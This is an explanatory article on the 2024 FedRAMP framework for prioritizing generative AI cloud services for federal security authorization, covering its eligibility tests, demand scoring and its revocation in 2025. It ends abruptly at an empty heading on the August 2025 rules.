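# The FedRAMP Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework for Generative AI Cloud Services

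## What FedRAMP does and what the 2023 executive order asked of it

The Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework set rules for deciding which cloud services would go first through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the US government's shared security review. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing, buildings and common technology services for the rest of the government, issued the framework in June 2024. GSA applied it first to generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. President Biden had called for the framework in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and it ended after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

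### Why an agency cannot simply buy a cloud AI service

Before a federal agency can use an AI chat service, which places government information on computers the agency does not control, two requirements must be met. *FedRAMP Updates* (Conrad, 2023), written by the program's acting director at the time, notes that federal policy requires a risk-based authorization for every information system. This authorization, called an authority to operate (ATO), is a senior agency official's formal acceptance of the risk of using the system. Cloud services also need a FedRAMP authorization, which is a finding that the service's security file meets common federal requirements and that other agencies can reuse the file.

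The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, decides which services need a FedRAMP authorization. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), a memorandum from OMB director Shalanda Young known as M-24-15, covers any cloud product that creates, collects, processes, stores or maintains unclassified federal information on an agency's behalf. It exempts search engines, social media, and widely available services that supply commercial information without collecting any from the government. A chatbot into which officials paste draft letters or case notes would probably not fit any of these exemptions.

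The authorization requirement applies more to using a product than to buying it. Young let agencies make a FedRAMP authorization a condition of winning a contract only if enough vendors could compete or an exception to the competition rules applied. An agency might therefore sign a contract with a company that had no authorization yet and still be unable to put its product to ordinary use.

### The path of one offering

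In 2024, a provider (the company) might have sought FedRAMP authorization for an offering (the service under review), such as a chat assistant. The January 2025 edition of FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* divides the work into preparation, authorization and continuous monitoring. FedRAMP has since begun to replace this route, and its *Agency Authorization Path* now includes a warning about the change.

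Preparation could start with an optional readiness assessment, in which an independent assessor (an accredited outside firm) examined the offering and reported whether it could meet federal requirements. An offering that passed appeared as "Ready" on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public catalogue. Every provider then had to find an agency willing to work with it, agree on a plan and hold a kickoff meeting. FedRAMP then listed the offering as "In Process".

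In the full assessment that followed, the assessor wrote a test plan, tested the offering and reported the risks it found, and the provider drew up a schedule for dealing with them. The plan, report and schedule, together with the provider's description of its security measures, made up the security package. FedRAMP's *JAB Authorization*, an archived page from 2020, lists the same four documents for the program's other main route.

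The partner agency read the package. According to FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization*, also archived in 2020, the agency could then approve the results or ask for more testing. If it accepted the remaining risk, it issued an ATO letter that covered only that agency. In an earlier edition of the playbook, FedRAMP stated that an authorizing official accepts the risk for his or her own agency.

The program office, the GSA staff who run FedRAMP, received the package and the letter only at this point, when the agency or the provider uploaded them to a secure repository. The office reviewed them, the provider dealt with any technical problems, and the office decided whether to grant the FedRAMP authorization. If it did, the Marketplace entry changed to "Authorized".

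A second agency could now skip most of the work. It still had to issue its own ATO, but the law required it to presume that the existing assessment was adequate for any use at the same or a lower impact level. The impact level is a federal grade for how much harm a breach would do. An agency could set the presumption aside if it had a demonstrable need for stricter security or found the package substantially deficient. The presumption also lasted only as long as the provider kept sending monthly and annual monitoring reports to the agencies using the service. By July 2024, Young wrote, agencies had reused authorizations hundreds of times across more than 300 offerings.

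Companies still complained that the path to authorization was too slow and expensive. FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* (2025) cites a Government Accountability Office report that found that providers struggled to understand the process and that the people involved were slow to answer one another. Many AI companies avoided the process by selling through a cloud service that was already authorized. OpenAI reached agencies through Microsoft, and Anthropic worked with Palantir and Amazon Web Services.

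### The bodies in charge

FedRAMP began in December 2011 with a memorandum from the federal chief information officer. In its early years the central body was the Joint Authorization Board (JAB). As FedRAMP described it in 2012, the JAB reviewed security packages and granted provisional authorizations, which agencies could use as the basis for their own authorizations to operate (ATOs). By the 2020s, a provider could typically either find a partner agency or try for one of the places the JAB kept for services in high demand.

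Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022. The Act established the program within GSA and created a FedRAMP Board, whose members OMB appoints from among federal technology leaders. The Board replaced the JAB but has a different role. It sets requirements and guidelines and is not expected to take part in approving individual packages. OMB added detail in M-24-15, issued on July 25, 2024, which rescinded the 2011 memorandum. M-24-15 also provided for "program authorizations", which the FedRAMP director can sign for an offering that has no partner agency but that several agencies could be expected to use.

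This reorganization was still under way when GSA drafted the AI framework. The Board was supposed to approve the list of technologies that would get priority, but the Board was not yet operating in January 2024. The program office therefore planned to take its first list from the executive order, without a Board decision.

### What the review does not test

A FedRAMP review concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of federal data. Outsiders should not be able to read the data or anyone alter it improperly, and the agency should be able to access it when needed. A GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that this protection extends to federal information that an AI system has tokenized (split into the units a language model works with) or otherwise processed algorithmically, unless the risk is negligible.

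FedRAMP reviewers check that federal data inside a system's technical boundary is secure, not whether the service does its job well. "FedRAMP is not evaluating if one plus one equals two," Conrad, by then the former acting director, told FedScoop about a hypothetical accounting system. By the same logic, a chat assistant that invents court cases could hold a FedRAMP authorization, provided that nobody could steal or tamper with the prompts.

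The program office took the same position on AI in the draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024). It wrote that authorization does not certify the quality of an offering's functions or its fit with an agency's needs, and it advised agencies deploying generative AI to consult their chief AI officers. IoT World Today's *Federal Framework Prioritizes Emerging Tech for Government Use* reported that the final version divided responsibilities the same way. The framework added some questions about the AI itself, but only to establish that an offering was the kind of product its provider claimed.

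### Section 10.1(f) of the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 10.1(f) covers the government's own use of generative AI (Federal Register, 2023). It first discourages agencies from imposing broad bans. Agencies should instead limit access to particular services based on specific risk assessments, and give their staff secure tools at least for experiments and for routine tasks that carry little risk to the public's rights. An agency that followed this advice needed services it was allowed to use, and the order's next paragraph addresses FedRAMP.

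That paragraph gave the Administrator of General Services, who heads GSA, 90 days to "develop and issue a framework" for prioritizing critical and emerging technologies in the FedRAMP authorization process. The Administrator had to coordinate with the director of OMB and consult the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, a panel of government and industry members, and any other agencies that seemed relevant.

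The framework had to start with generative AI offerings that had one of these as their primary purpose:

- chat interfaces based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots
- tools that generate and debug code
- the application programming interfaces (APIs) associated with these, through which other software can call the AI
- image generators that work from a prompt

The framework also had to apply for at least two years after it was issued. The order left GSA to decide how many offerings could go first and how to choose them.

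The order only "encouraged" agencies' chief information officers, security chiefs and authorizing officials to prioritize generative AI when granting their own ATOs. None of this applied to national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum.

### From draft to final version

The order gave GSA 90 days from signing to issue a framework, which set the deadline at January 28, 2024. FedRAMP's draft is dated January 26, two days before the deadline, but its cover is marked "draft" and "pre-decisional". Whether a draft counts as issuing a framework is debatable, and if it does not, GSA missed the deadline by five months.

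Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes 'fast pass' approval process for AI tools* wrongly dates the draft to March 2024. The document itself has an earlier date, and Bourne and Alvarado (2024) discussed the draft in a law-firm post, *Emerging AI Landscape*, on February 29. The comment period closed in March, with a deadline of March 11 according to Edwards (2024) in *GSA Solicits Comments on Draft FedRAMP Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*.

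GSA received more than 200 comments on the draft and released the final version on June 27, 2024 (*Making access to AI a priority*, 2024). The two-year minimum, counted from that date, would have run to late June 2026. Changes from the draft affected how FedRAMP would recognize a qualifying AI service, how many it could accept, and how it would measure demand. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *FedRAMP Finalizes Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* describes the final text as close to the draft, with one key change to the evidence providers had to give about their AI.

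M-24-15 followed four weeks later and applied the same idea more broadly. In it, Young instructed GSA to favour products that agencies were asking for, as well as critical or emerging technologies that might otherwise be unavailable to them. She cited the 2022 Act as the source of GSA's responsibility to write such criteria, so GSA's power to decide what FedRAMP reviews first did not depend on the executive order alone.

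### What prioritization changed

Prioritization meant that the program office would review an offering earlier than it otherwise would have. In the draft, FedRAMP said that a chosen offering would move near the front of the line, but that the authorization process, once begun, would take about as long as for any comparable offering. GSA described the final version similarly, as the normal process with an accelerated start.

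The framework created no new path to authorization. An offering that won priority continued along whichever existing path it had already agreed with the program office. Some descriptions suggested more than this: the draft referred to "skip the line" access, and Nextgov's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024) reported that FedRAMP would fast-track chosen providers for agency use. Separately from the framework, M-24-15 provided for a new temporary authorization that would let agencies try out a service for up to twelve months.

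In a post that Federal News Network quoted on the day of the framework's release, the program office wrote that it held prioritized services to the same security standards as all others and reviewed them in the same way. As a condition of priority, GSA also required that AI services use government data for general AI training only if the customer opted in.

Offerings without priority stayed in the ordinary queue. "Prioritization is not a blocker," Ryan Palmer, an adviser at FedRAMP, told Federal News Network. That is true, but with a fixed number of reviewers, moving one offering forward makes another wait longer. The program office clearly had this in mind when it capped the number of places, since it warned in the draft that prioritizing too many products could wipe out the benefit.

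FedRAMP's program office stated in both the draft and the June guidance, *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024), that prioritization governed its own work and did not change partner agencies' internal priorities. This limited how much time a provider could save. On the agency path, the program office did not control how long it took to find a partner, pass the assessor's tests, or get the first ATO. FedRAMP acknowledged in the draft that the whole process would speed up only if agencies, assessors, and providers each prioritized their own share of the work.

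## Which generative AI services could qualify

An offering could get priority only if it did something that FedRAMP had already put on a priority list. The January 2024 draft called the entries on this list capabilities, which are narrower than technologies. For example, generative AI is a technology, and a chat interface is one of its capabilities. The draft included a procedure for choosing capabilities and tests for deciding which offerings had them.

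### How a capability got onto the list

In the first step, the councils of federal chief information officers (CIOs) and chief information security officers (CISOs) would nominate technologies that agencies had started to need. They would do this at least once a year, in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the independent assessors and FedRAMP's advisory committee.

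The program office would then narrow the nominations to at most three capabilities and write an impact assessment. The assessment would cover how well industry and the assessors understood the technology and its security, whether the office had the expertise and staff to review it, and what the extra work would cost. A technology that agencies badly wanted might therefore miss the list because too few people knew how to review it.

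The FedRAMP Board would make the final decision. The program office would then publish criteria and a request form, and search the packages it already held for offerings that now qualified. FedRAMP's targets were one week for the proposal, one week for the Board's decision and two months for publishing the criteria. Even on schedule, providers would have waited about two and a half months before they could apply under a new capability.

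A capability would come off the list when enough offerings were available or the Board chose to remove it. Offerings already under review would continue on their existing path. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the same five steps in the final version but names only the CIO Council as the nominating body.

The program office planned to issue the first list without a Board decision because the Board was not yet operating and the executive order had already named the capabilities, which left little for a vote to change. The office also planned to set the evaluation criteria without the Board, although the order gave the office much more discretion over those.

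### How many offerings could get priority

The draft took three capabilities from the executive order: chat interfaces, coding tools and image generators. It allowed three offerings for each, so nine could get priority. FedRAMP reasoned that "a prioritization process should exclude more candidates than it includes."

Eric Mill, GSA's director of cloud strategy, defended the limit in Federal News Network's *GSA’s emerging tech framework is a priority setter for AI*. He said FedRAMP serves the whole cloud market, and GSA did not want its urgency about AI to make other services wait even longer. FedRAMP was already seeing established cloud services add AI features, and Mill expected to see more.

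The draft was inconsistent about what the limit counted. FedRAMP said in the summary that it would stop after giving three offerings priority, but in the detailed rules that it would stop after three had received authorization. Under the detailed rules, a fourth and fifth chat assistant could have moved up the queue while the first three were still under review. An offering that was authorized without priority would apparently also have counted towards the three.

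The final version seems to have used the target number in both ways. FedRAMP's June 2024 guidance said that if applications exceeded a capability's target, FedRAMP would choose the offerings with the most demand. The final framework, as Federal News Network quoted it, also provided for removing a capability once the marketplace had the target number of offerings.

Commenters on the draft objected to the limits. FedRAMP adviser Ryan Palmer told Federal News Network that the program office had tried to make clear that the limits were flexible and that more AI services could get priority after the first batch if agencies needed them. GSA also announced that the number could grow with agency demand, but did not say how much demand would justify an increase.

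GSA expected to prioritize up to twelve offerings at first. The limit rose from nine in the draft because FedRAMP added a fourth capability, general-purpose APIs. The draft had treated API access as a way of using a chat, code or image service, so a company selling a model for developers to build on would have competed for the same three places as a finished chat assistant. According to MeriTalk, GSA said a separate capability let it prioritize both kinds of service "without them competing against each other."

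This change left a contradiction in the final text. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the passage on governance still allowed "up to three capabilities" at a time, while the list had four. GSA may not have regarded APIs as a fully new capability, since it described them as general-purpose API versions of the other three. The wording may also be left over from the draft. In practice the program office worked with four capabilities, since the twelve places it announced amount to three for each.

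### The tests for an offering

Under the draft, an offering had to pass three tests. Its core features had to let users or developers interact with generative AI, the "primary purpose" test taken from the executive order. It also had to run on a foundation model and match the description of at least one listed capability.

FedRAMP defined a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is useful in a wide range of contexts. The model would "generally" have been released to the public after September 2022. FedRAMP gave no reason for this date, which falls about two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The size requirement could have excluded image generators, many of which had only a few billion parameters at the time.

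The capability descriptions included both required and optional features. A chat product had to interpret open-ended input and respond appropriately. A coding tool had to recognize the programming language, write complete functions from a prompt, debug code and revise its answers on request, but translating code into another language was optional. An image generator had to create new images with neural networks and could optionally edit a picture the user supplied.

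Suppose a company sold a chat assistant, built on a 70-billion-parameter language model released in 2023, that did little besides give written answers to officials' typed questions. It would pass all three tests. The company would tick "chat interfaces" on the request form and describe the product in no more than a page. It could vouch for its answers on the form itself or submit an assessor's statement instead.

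Suppose another company sold software for managing benefit claims and added a button that summarized a claimant's file with the same language model. The model would qualify, but the product would be mainly for tracking claims. FedRAMP warned in the draft that products with generative AI embedded in something broader "may not receive prioritization." The claims software would go into the ordinary queue, even if its summaries were as good as the chat assistant's.

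Many cases between these two are unclear, such as an office suite that a company sells mainly for its AI assistant. GSA knew the distinction was hard to make and, as Edwards reported, asked commenters how FedRAMP could best judge a product's primary purpose.

The final version kept the requirement that an offering match a listed capability. In the June guidance, FedRAMP asked each provider to briefly describe how its offering met a listed capability and said it would check that the offering had it. The final version probably also kept the primary-purpose test, since the executive order required it and GSA reserved the new API places for offerings "primarily focused" on building generative AI into other systems.

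It is unclear whether FedRAMP kept the September 2022 date. The June guidance includes neither the date nor the foundation-model requirement. It refers providers to a separate list of capabilities but has blank placeholders instead of links. GSA's announcement of the final version does not mention the date either.

Under the final framework, as quoted by Federal News Network, providers that already held an authorization had to work with their authorizing official and file a significant change request to add a new AI offering to that authorization. FedRAMP uses these requests for major changes to an authorized system.

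### The benchmark rule in the draft

Under FedRAMP's original plan, each applicant had to supplement its description with a score for the model behind its product on at least one third-party benchmark, a standard test for AI models. FedRAMP planned to set the pass mark at the top quartile of the benchmark's public leaderboard, a ranking of models by score, on the day it published the final framework. If a leaderboard had 200 models, a score that matched the 50th-best would pass. The provider also had to explain why the benchmark was relevant to its product and disclose any part it had played in creating the test.

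The draft listed seven benchmarks for chat interfaces, and two each for coding tools and image generators. Three of them show how different these tests were:

- MMLU, listed for chat, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects.
- HumanEval, listed for both chat and coding, asks a model to write short programs and runs them to see if they work.
- CLIPScore, listed for image generators, measures how closely a picture matches a piece of text.

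FedRAMP insisted that the scores would establish eligibility and were not a judgement of a product's overall quality. This is hard to reconcile with the top-quartile rule, which would have excluded a chat assistant with an average score because it performed worse than its rivals, not because it was a different kind of product. FedRAMP even wrote in the same appendix that the choice of algorithm mattered less than whether the AI produced accurate outputs.

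The choice of leaderboard would also have affected which services qualified. For MMLU, FedRAMP linked to a ranking of openly released models hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, so the pass mark for a commercial chat service would have depended on how many weak open models other people had submitted. Because the scores were for models rather than the products built on them, two companies with very different products built on the same model could have reported the same result.

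GSA asked commenters how to keep the benchmarks focused on eligibility, who should choose them, and whether agencies needed more information on which benchmarks suited which uses. Mill told Federal News Network that the main question for commenters was whether GSA was "measuring this right."

### Why FedRAMP dropped the benchmarks

According to Palmer, commenters generally liked the benchmarks, but some asked how the scores related to the ways different agencies would use the products. This concern seems well founded. The draft's list for chat interfaces included HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but an agency that wants help drafting replies to the public learns little from a model's score on it. FedRAMP also wrongly described HumanEval in the draft as a test of scientific reasoning and question answering.

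The program office gave a different main reason when it dropped the rule in June. In a post quoted by Federal News Network, it wrote that AI was developing so fast that keeping benchmarks relevant across diverse uses would probably have taken "an impractical amount of ongoing changes." Nextgov reported that another reason was the lack of adequate benchmarks for standardizing comparisons.

The prediction has proved largely correct for MMLU and HumanEval. By 2025 the leading models scored around 90 percent or higher on both, so the tests barely distinguished them. A top-quartile threshold fixed in June 2024 would soon have admitted nearly every new model from a major developer, and FedRAMP would have had to keep raising it. The prediction is harder to judge for CLIPScore, because it is a formula that people can apply to any set of images and prompts and has no fixed list of questions.

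But this is a better argument against ranking models than against testing them. If FedRAMP only wanted to know whether a product could write code, a low, fixed pass mark on HumanEval would have worked for years, however many models scored near the top. The complaint about agency use cases would have remained, although agencies were responsible for judging a product's suitability anyway.

### What a model card could show

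Providers had to submit public links to model cards instead of a score. A model card is a document in which a developer describes an AI model. Google researchers introduced the idea in 2018, according to *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024). *AI System Disclosures*, by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists the typical contents: basic facts about the model, measurements of its performance, the uses its developer intended, and unintended uses the developer can foresee.

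According to IoT World Today's report on the final framework, FedRAMP wanted model cards to cover the model's suitable uses, its training data and how recent that data was, and any limitations, biases or risks. The program office would use the cards only to check that the AI was the type of capability the provider advertised. For example, if a company applied with an image generator but linked to the card of a model that only produces text, a reviewer would notice the mismatch. Agencies could also consult the cards when deciding how to use a product.

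However, reviewers could not determine a product's primary purpose from its model card. The chat assistant and the claims software in the earlier examples run on the same model, so both companies could link to the same card. Reviewers had to rely on each provider's description of its product to tell them apart. A card also does not prove that the provider is running the model described, or that the model works as well as its developer reports, since developers usually write the cards themselves.

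Requiring the links to be public probably excluded some companies. IoT World Today noted that some providers keep their model cards secret. Those providers would have had to publish a card or give up their claim to priority. Agency officials may also have found published cards of limited use, since Huang and colleagues point out that developers write them for a technical audience.

### Training on government data

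The final version also added the opt-in condition on using government data for what GSA called "general AI training." If an official pasted a draft letter into a chat assistant, the provider could process the letter to produce a reply, but could not train its general models on it unless the customer had agreed beforehand.

The default matters because a company may offer the same general model to many customers. Text used in training can sometimes reappear in a model's answers, and it is hard to remove once the model is trained. GSA said only that the rule would help AI meet agencies' security and privacy needs.

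GSA's announcement does not define general AI training. The phrase seems to allow adapting a model to one agency's work and keeping the result inside that agency, a distinction that FedRAMP drew more clearly in its 2025 criteria. The announcement also does not specify whether the agency itself had to consent or whether an individual employee could do so by changing a setting. A model card would have done little to help check compliance, because it describes the data used to build a model before release, not what the provider later does with customers' prompts.

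An AI company in the ordinary queue did not have to accept the rule to be reviewed, but an agency could still put the same restriction in its contract.

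## How applications were scored and placed in the queue

The provider of a qualifying offering still had to show that government customers wanted it. The provider submitted a request form describing the service and the listed capability it matched, and a separate demand form describing each customer it wanted FedRAMP to count. In FedRAMP's example, a company first files three demand forms, one for its agency sponsor and two for other agencies. It files four more over the next month as it answers agencies' requests for information or quotes.

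FedRAMP planned two application windows a year, and a provider that applied between them would wait for the next one. GSA opened the first window on June 27, 2024, the day it released the framework, and set a deadline of August 31. FedRAMP staff could call the contacts named on the demand forms to confirm the demand, and could ask the provider further questions. FedRAMP promised every applicant an answer within 30 days of the window's closing, or by September 30 for the first round.

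In the January draft, FedRAMP aimed to decide each request within one week, or two at most. Under the final rules, a company that applied on the first day could wait 95 days for a decision, but FedRAMP could compare all the applicants before it gave out any places. Under the draft, an early applicant with modest demand might have taken a place before a stronger one applied.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an offering became eligible only after an independent assessor had completed its security assessment. Applicants had therefore done most of the expensive work before their offerings became eligible.

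### What counted as demand

FedRAMP converted the demand forms into a score:

| Type of customer | Points each | Most customers counted | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal customer, or an agency willing to partner | 1 | No limit (at least one required) | No limit |
| Indirect customer | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Potential customer | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |

An offering needed at least 3 points, including at least one current customer, by the time the window closed.

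An agency without a contract still counted as a current customer if it was willing to work with the provider on an authorization, and it earned the same full point as an agency with a contract. Reviewers could tell the two apart because the demand form asked for the contract's number and dates and the status of the agency's ATO, but the difference did not affect the score. A provider could therefore gain a lot by collecting expressions of interest from several agencies. FedRAMP's main protection against this was its right to call the agency contacts.

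An indirect customer was another cloud service that already had a FedRAMP authorization and used the applicant's product. This category suited companies whose AI models run inside other companies' software. FedRAMP planned to check claimed indirect customers against the other service's architecture diagrams, and it told applicants to leave out resellers. It is unclear how FedRAMP would have counted a cloud platform that both hosts a company's model and sells access to it. FedRAMP also asked how many agency ATOs the other service had, but did not explain whether a service with more ATOs counted for more. Its worked example multiplies only the number of indirect customers.

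The category of potential customers was much broader. It included agencies that had requested information, proposals or quotes in the previous 18 months and received a response from the provider, and agencies that used a commercial or on-premise version of the product and were interested in moving to the cloud version under review. State, local, tribal and territorial governments and federally funded research centers also counted. A provider could also submit its own sales plan if it was based on agencies' needs and spending. FedRAMP valued each potential customer at a quarter of a point and stopped counting at eight, probably because answering a request for information commits neither side to a purchase.

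FedRAMP used the list on the Federal Register's website to determine what counted as a separate agency. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted as two customers, although both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services. Several contracts within CMS counted as one customer. FedRAMP also did not count the same demand twice. A provider earned a single quarter point for two proposals to one agency, and no additional points for answering a request from an agency that was already a current customer.

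Customer size did not affect the score under these rules, so a commission with a few dozen staff counted as much as an agency with tens of thousands. A company that sold separately to three agencies within one department would have reached the threshold, while a rival with a single department-wide contract might have earned only 1 point.

### Working through the scores

The applicant in FedRAMP's example exactly meets the threshold, with 1 point from its one current customer, 1 from its two indirect customers and 1 from its four potential customers. The table below compares it with three invented applicants.

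| Applicant | Current | Indirect | Potential | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's example | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Meets the threshold |
| Company A | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | Fails, with no current customer |
| Company B | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 | Meets the threshold |
| Company C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Meets the threshold and outranks B |

Company A fails even though it has more points than FedRAMP's example. Company B already has the maximum score in both capped categories, which together add at most 4 points, so a ninth potential customer would not raise its score. It can catch up with Company C only by finding another federal agency.

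When a capability had more qualifying applicants than places, FedRAMP chose the offerings with the highest demand. For example, with three places for chat interfaces, a chat assistant that scored 5 would lose to three rivals that each had six agencies and nothing else counting toward their scores. FedRAMP did not explain in the June guidance how it would break a tie.

In the draft, the program office would also use the scores to rank the offerings that had won priority. If an applicant failed the AI criteria, the office would tell the provider and its partner agency how long the ordinary review was likely to take.

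### The preference for current customers

FedRAMP's former board, the JAB, used these point values before the AI framework did, according to Carahsoft's *Joint Authorization Board (JAB)* (2022), a summary by a company that resells technology to the government. The JAB, which accepted about twelve offerings a year, gave 1 point for current demand, 0.5 for indirect demand and 0.25 for potential demand, and required the equivalent of six federal customers. To break ties, it checked whether an offering had passed its readiness assessment. In the January draft, FedRAMP referred AI companies to the JAB's demand worksheet.

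The final framework kept the point values and set the threshold at half the JAB's. GSA said it had adjusted the formula to focus on providers with "current demand, not just future demand." Since the point values match the JAB's, the new emphasis probably came from the caps and the requirement to have a current customer. Carahsoft mentions neither in its account of the JAB's rules. A company could have met the JAB's minimum with 24 potential customers and no current ones, based on the point values alone.

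This preference is reasonable because the program office had few reviewers, and a review is more useful if agencies are ready to act on the result. A company's sales forecast is weak evidence of that readiness, while an agency that has signed a contract or offered to sponsor the service has made some commitment. Eric Mill of GSA defended prioritization more broadly, telling Federal News Network that FedRAMP was "not just a first in, first out program" and should organize its work around the government's strategic goals.

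A company may lack federal customers because it lacks an authorization, so its low score might reflect the rules more than a lack of interest in its product. Ranking by number of agencies makes this problem worse because it favors companies that already have federal contracts and the sales staff to win more.

The requirement for one current customer probably excluded few companies by itself, however, because a provider already needed an agency partner to get authorized. FedRAMP had closed the JAB route in May 2024 and had not yet opened its replacement. In a letter to GSA that September, the House Oversight Committee (2024) quoted an email in which FedRAMP staff told a provider that agency sponsorship was still the only available path. A company without a willing agency could have gained little from being prioritized, so the bias toward established sellers came mostly from how applications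 were ranked.

Published criticism at the time focused more on sponsorship in general than on the demand score. One member of the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee called sponsorship one of the hardest parts of getting authorized, in notes attached to an undated draft of the committee's *2024 FedRAMP Recommendations to the GSA Administrator*. The member added that companies often face huge upfront costs for consultants, assessors and separate government systems before any agency has invested in them. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, wrote in July 2024 that many agencies struggled to sponsor even one new service a year and that several sponsored none. The demand score favored companies that had already found a sponsor, but it gave agencies no new reason to sponsor anyone.

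### The part of the wait that priority could shorten

Priority shortened only the wait before the authorization process began, as FedRAMP had said in the draft. This best describes the JAB route, where a provider had to be selected before the board would review its package. On the agency route, a provider entered the program office's queue only after the agency had granted an ATO, so priority did not shorten the time it took to get one.

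Estimates of the wait in the program office's queue vary. A member of the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee put it at 30 weeks, starting after the agency had granted its ATO. If that is right, an offering moved straight to the front would have saved at most about seven months.

The official figures are higher. In a September 2025 retrospective, FedRAMP (2025) wrote that final authorization was taking more than a year, and at times nearly two, at the start of fiscal 2025 (October 2024). Nearly 90 services were in the backlog, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that year. At that rate, the last service in line would have waited about 21 months. A new company that managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

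FedRAMP published these figures while promoting the old system's replacement, so it had a reason to call the earlier period a "crisis." But a backlog of 90 and a target of 50 do imply long waits. The two estimates may also differ because the committee member was describing the queue, while FedRAMP may have included the review that followed it.

By FedRAMP's figures, priority might have saved some companies a year or more. But twelve AI services would have taken up almost a quarter of the 50 reviews planned for the year and could have delayed a service behind them in the queue by nearly three months.

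A place near the front of the queue was also not guaranteed to last. When FedRAMP closed the JAB route, it paused the applications of companies the board had already prioritized. On August 12, 2024, it announced it would work with a limited number of them on program authorizations. A month later, it sent the email about agency sponsorship. According to the House Oversight Committee, some of these companies had by then waited almost a year for clear guidance.

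### AI services added to an existing authorization

A company that wanted to add a generative AI product to an existing authorization had to file a significant change request instead of applying for priority. FedRAMP's guidance on these requests, *CSP Significant Change Policies and Procedures*, has a section on new offerings and features. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x update on significant change process and assessment scope standards* lists new technology and external services as examples of significant changes. It also notes that an agency could suspend or revoke a provider's authorization for skipping the request.

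The separate route made sense because these companies' original services had already been through the program office, and they now needed an agency to approve the changes. Moving them up the program office's queue would not have sped up that approval.

Agencies were often slow to decide. FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, an April 2025 proposal to let providers make most changes without prior approval, called the existing process a "devastating bottleneck." FedRAMP wrote in its retrospective that a few overburdened agency security teams were holding up new technology across the government.

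Established providers may still have had the faster route. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, estimated in December 2023 that a significant change request took 4 to 12 months and a new product review took 12 to 18. By those figures, a company that added a chat assistant to its already authorized office software could have gotten approval before a newcomer with a similar assistant, unless priority shortened the newcomer's review by several months.

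## The end of the framework and the AI priority rules that followed

The first application window closed on August 31, 2024, and FedRAMP had promised answers by September 30. No public list of any services it chose is known, and FedScoop named none when it reported the framework's end. According to GSA (2024) minutes, FedRAMP staff briefed the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee on the framework that July, but applications were still open then. FedRAMP may have chosen several services or none, and told only the applicants.

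By early 2025, FedRAMP had replaced the two yearly windows with rolling applications, so it could no longer compare all applicants at once. The change would make sense if FedRAMP still had open places and didn't need to rank anyone.

FedRAMP wrote in its September 2025 retrospective that by December 2024 its overriding priority was clearing the general backlog, and that it moved nearly all its staff to that work. It was also under outside pressure to concentrate on the few companies that the JAB had left waiting. The long retrospective does not mention the AI framework, so the framework may have had little effect on FedRAMP's work. However, FedRAMP was writing under a new administration that had no reason to credit the framework.

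### How the framework ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On January 28, FedRAMP removed the framework's page from its website "per" Trump's rescission order, according to a one-line changelog entry that is the only known official notice. In early February, FedScoop reported that the framework no longer existed, citing an unnamed person with direct knowledge. GSA did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

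The framework lasted seven months, about 17 months short of the order's two-year minimum. That minimum no longer bound GSA because Trump had revoked the order.

GSA could probably have kept the framework. The FedRAMP Authorization Act and M-24-15 were still in force, and FedRAMP cites both as the authority for FedRAMP 20x, the new review process that GSA announced in March 2025. Prioritization also did not need much legal authority, since FedRAMP had described it in the draft as a way of organizing its own work. In a second AI order, on January 23, Trump had officials review the actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind only those that conflicted with his new policy.

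The list of AI capabilities was harder to defend, because FedRAMP had based it on Biden's order rather than a Board vote. Without the order, FedRAMP would have needed a vote or some other reason to put generative AI first. It did not discuss this in its notice, and it had no published AI priority for more than six months afterwards.

### AI services on other companies' clouds

Without the framework, an AI company could apply to FedRAMP like any other provider or sell through an authorized cloud, as OpenAI already did through Microsoft and Anthropic did through Amazon and Palantir. FedScoop reported that FedRAMP had cleared several authorized providers to offer agencies AI tools, including some built on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for hosting OpenAI's models.

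A company that sold this way depended on a cloud provider that might also be a competitor. Agencies also did not necessarily get the same product as the public. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, for example, is a version that agencies host themselves on Azure OpenAI.

Companies that already had authorized software of their own were better placed. Around March 2025, soon after the framework ended, Google announced that its AI assistant, Gemini, had reached FedRAMP High, the strictest level, within its Workspace office software. Google therefore did not need the framework for this authorization.

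OpenAI had less success with the ordinary route. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*, it had talked to the US Agency for International Development, its first enterprise customer in government, about help with the FedRAMP process. The new administration then shut down most of that agency. Even under the 2024 framework, OpenAI would still have had to find another sponsor.

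### The rules of August 2025

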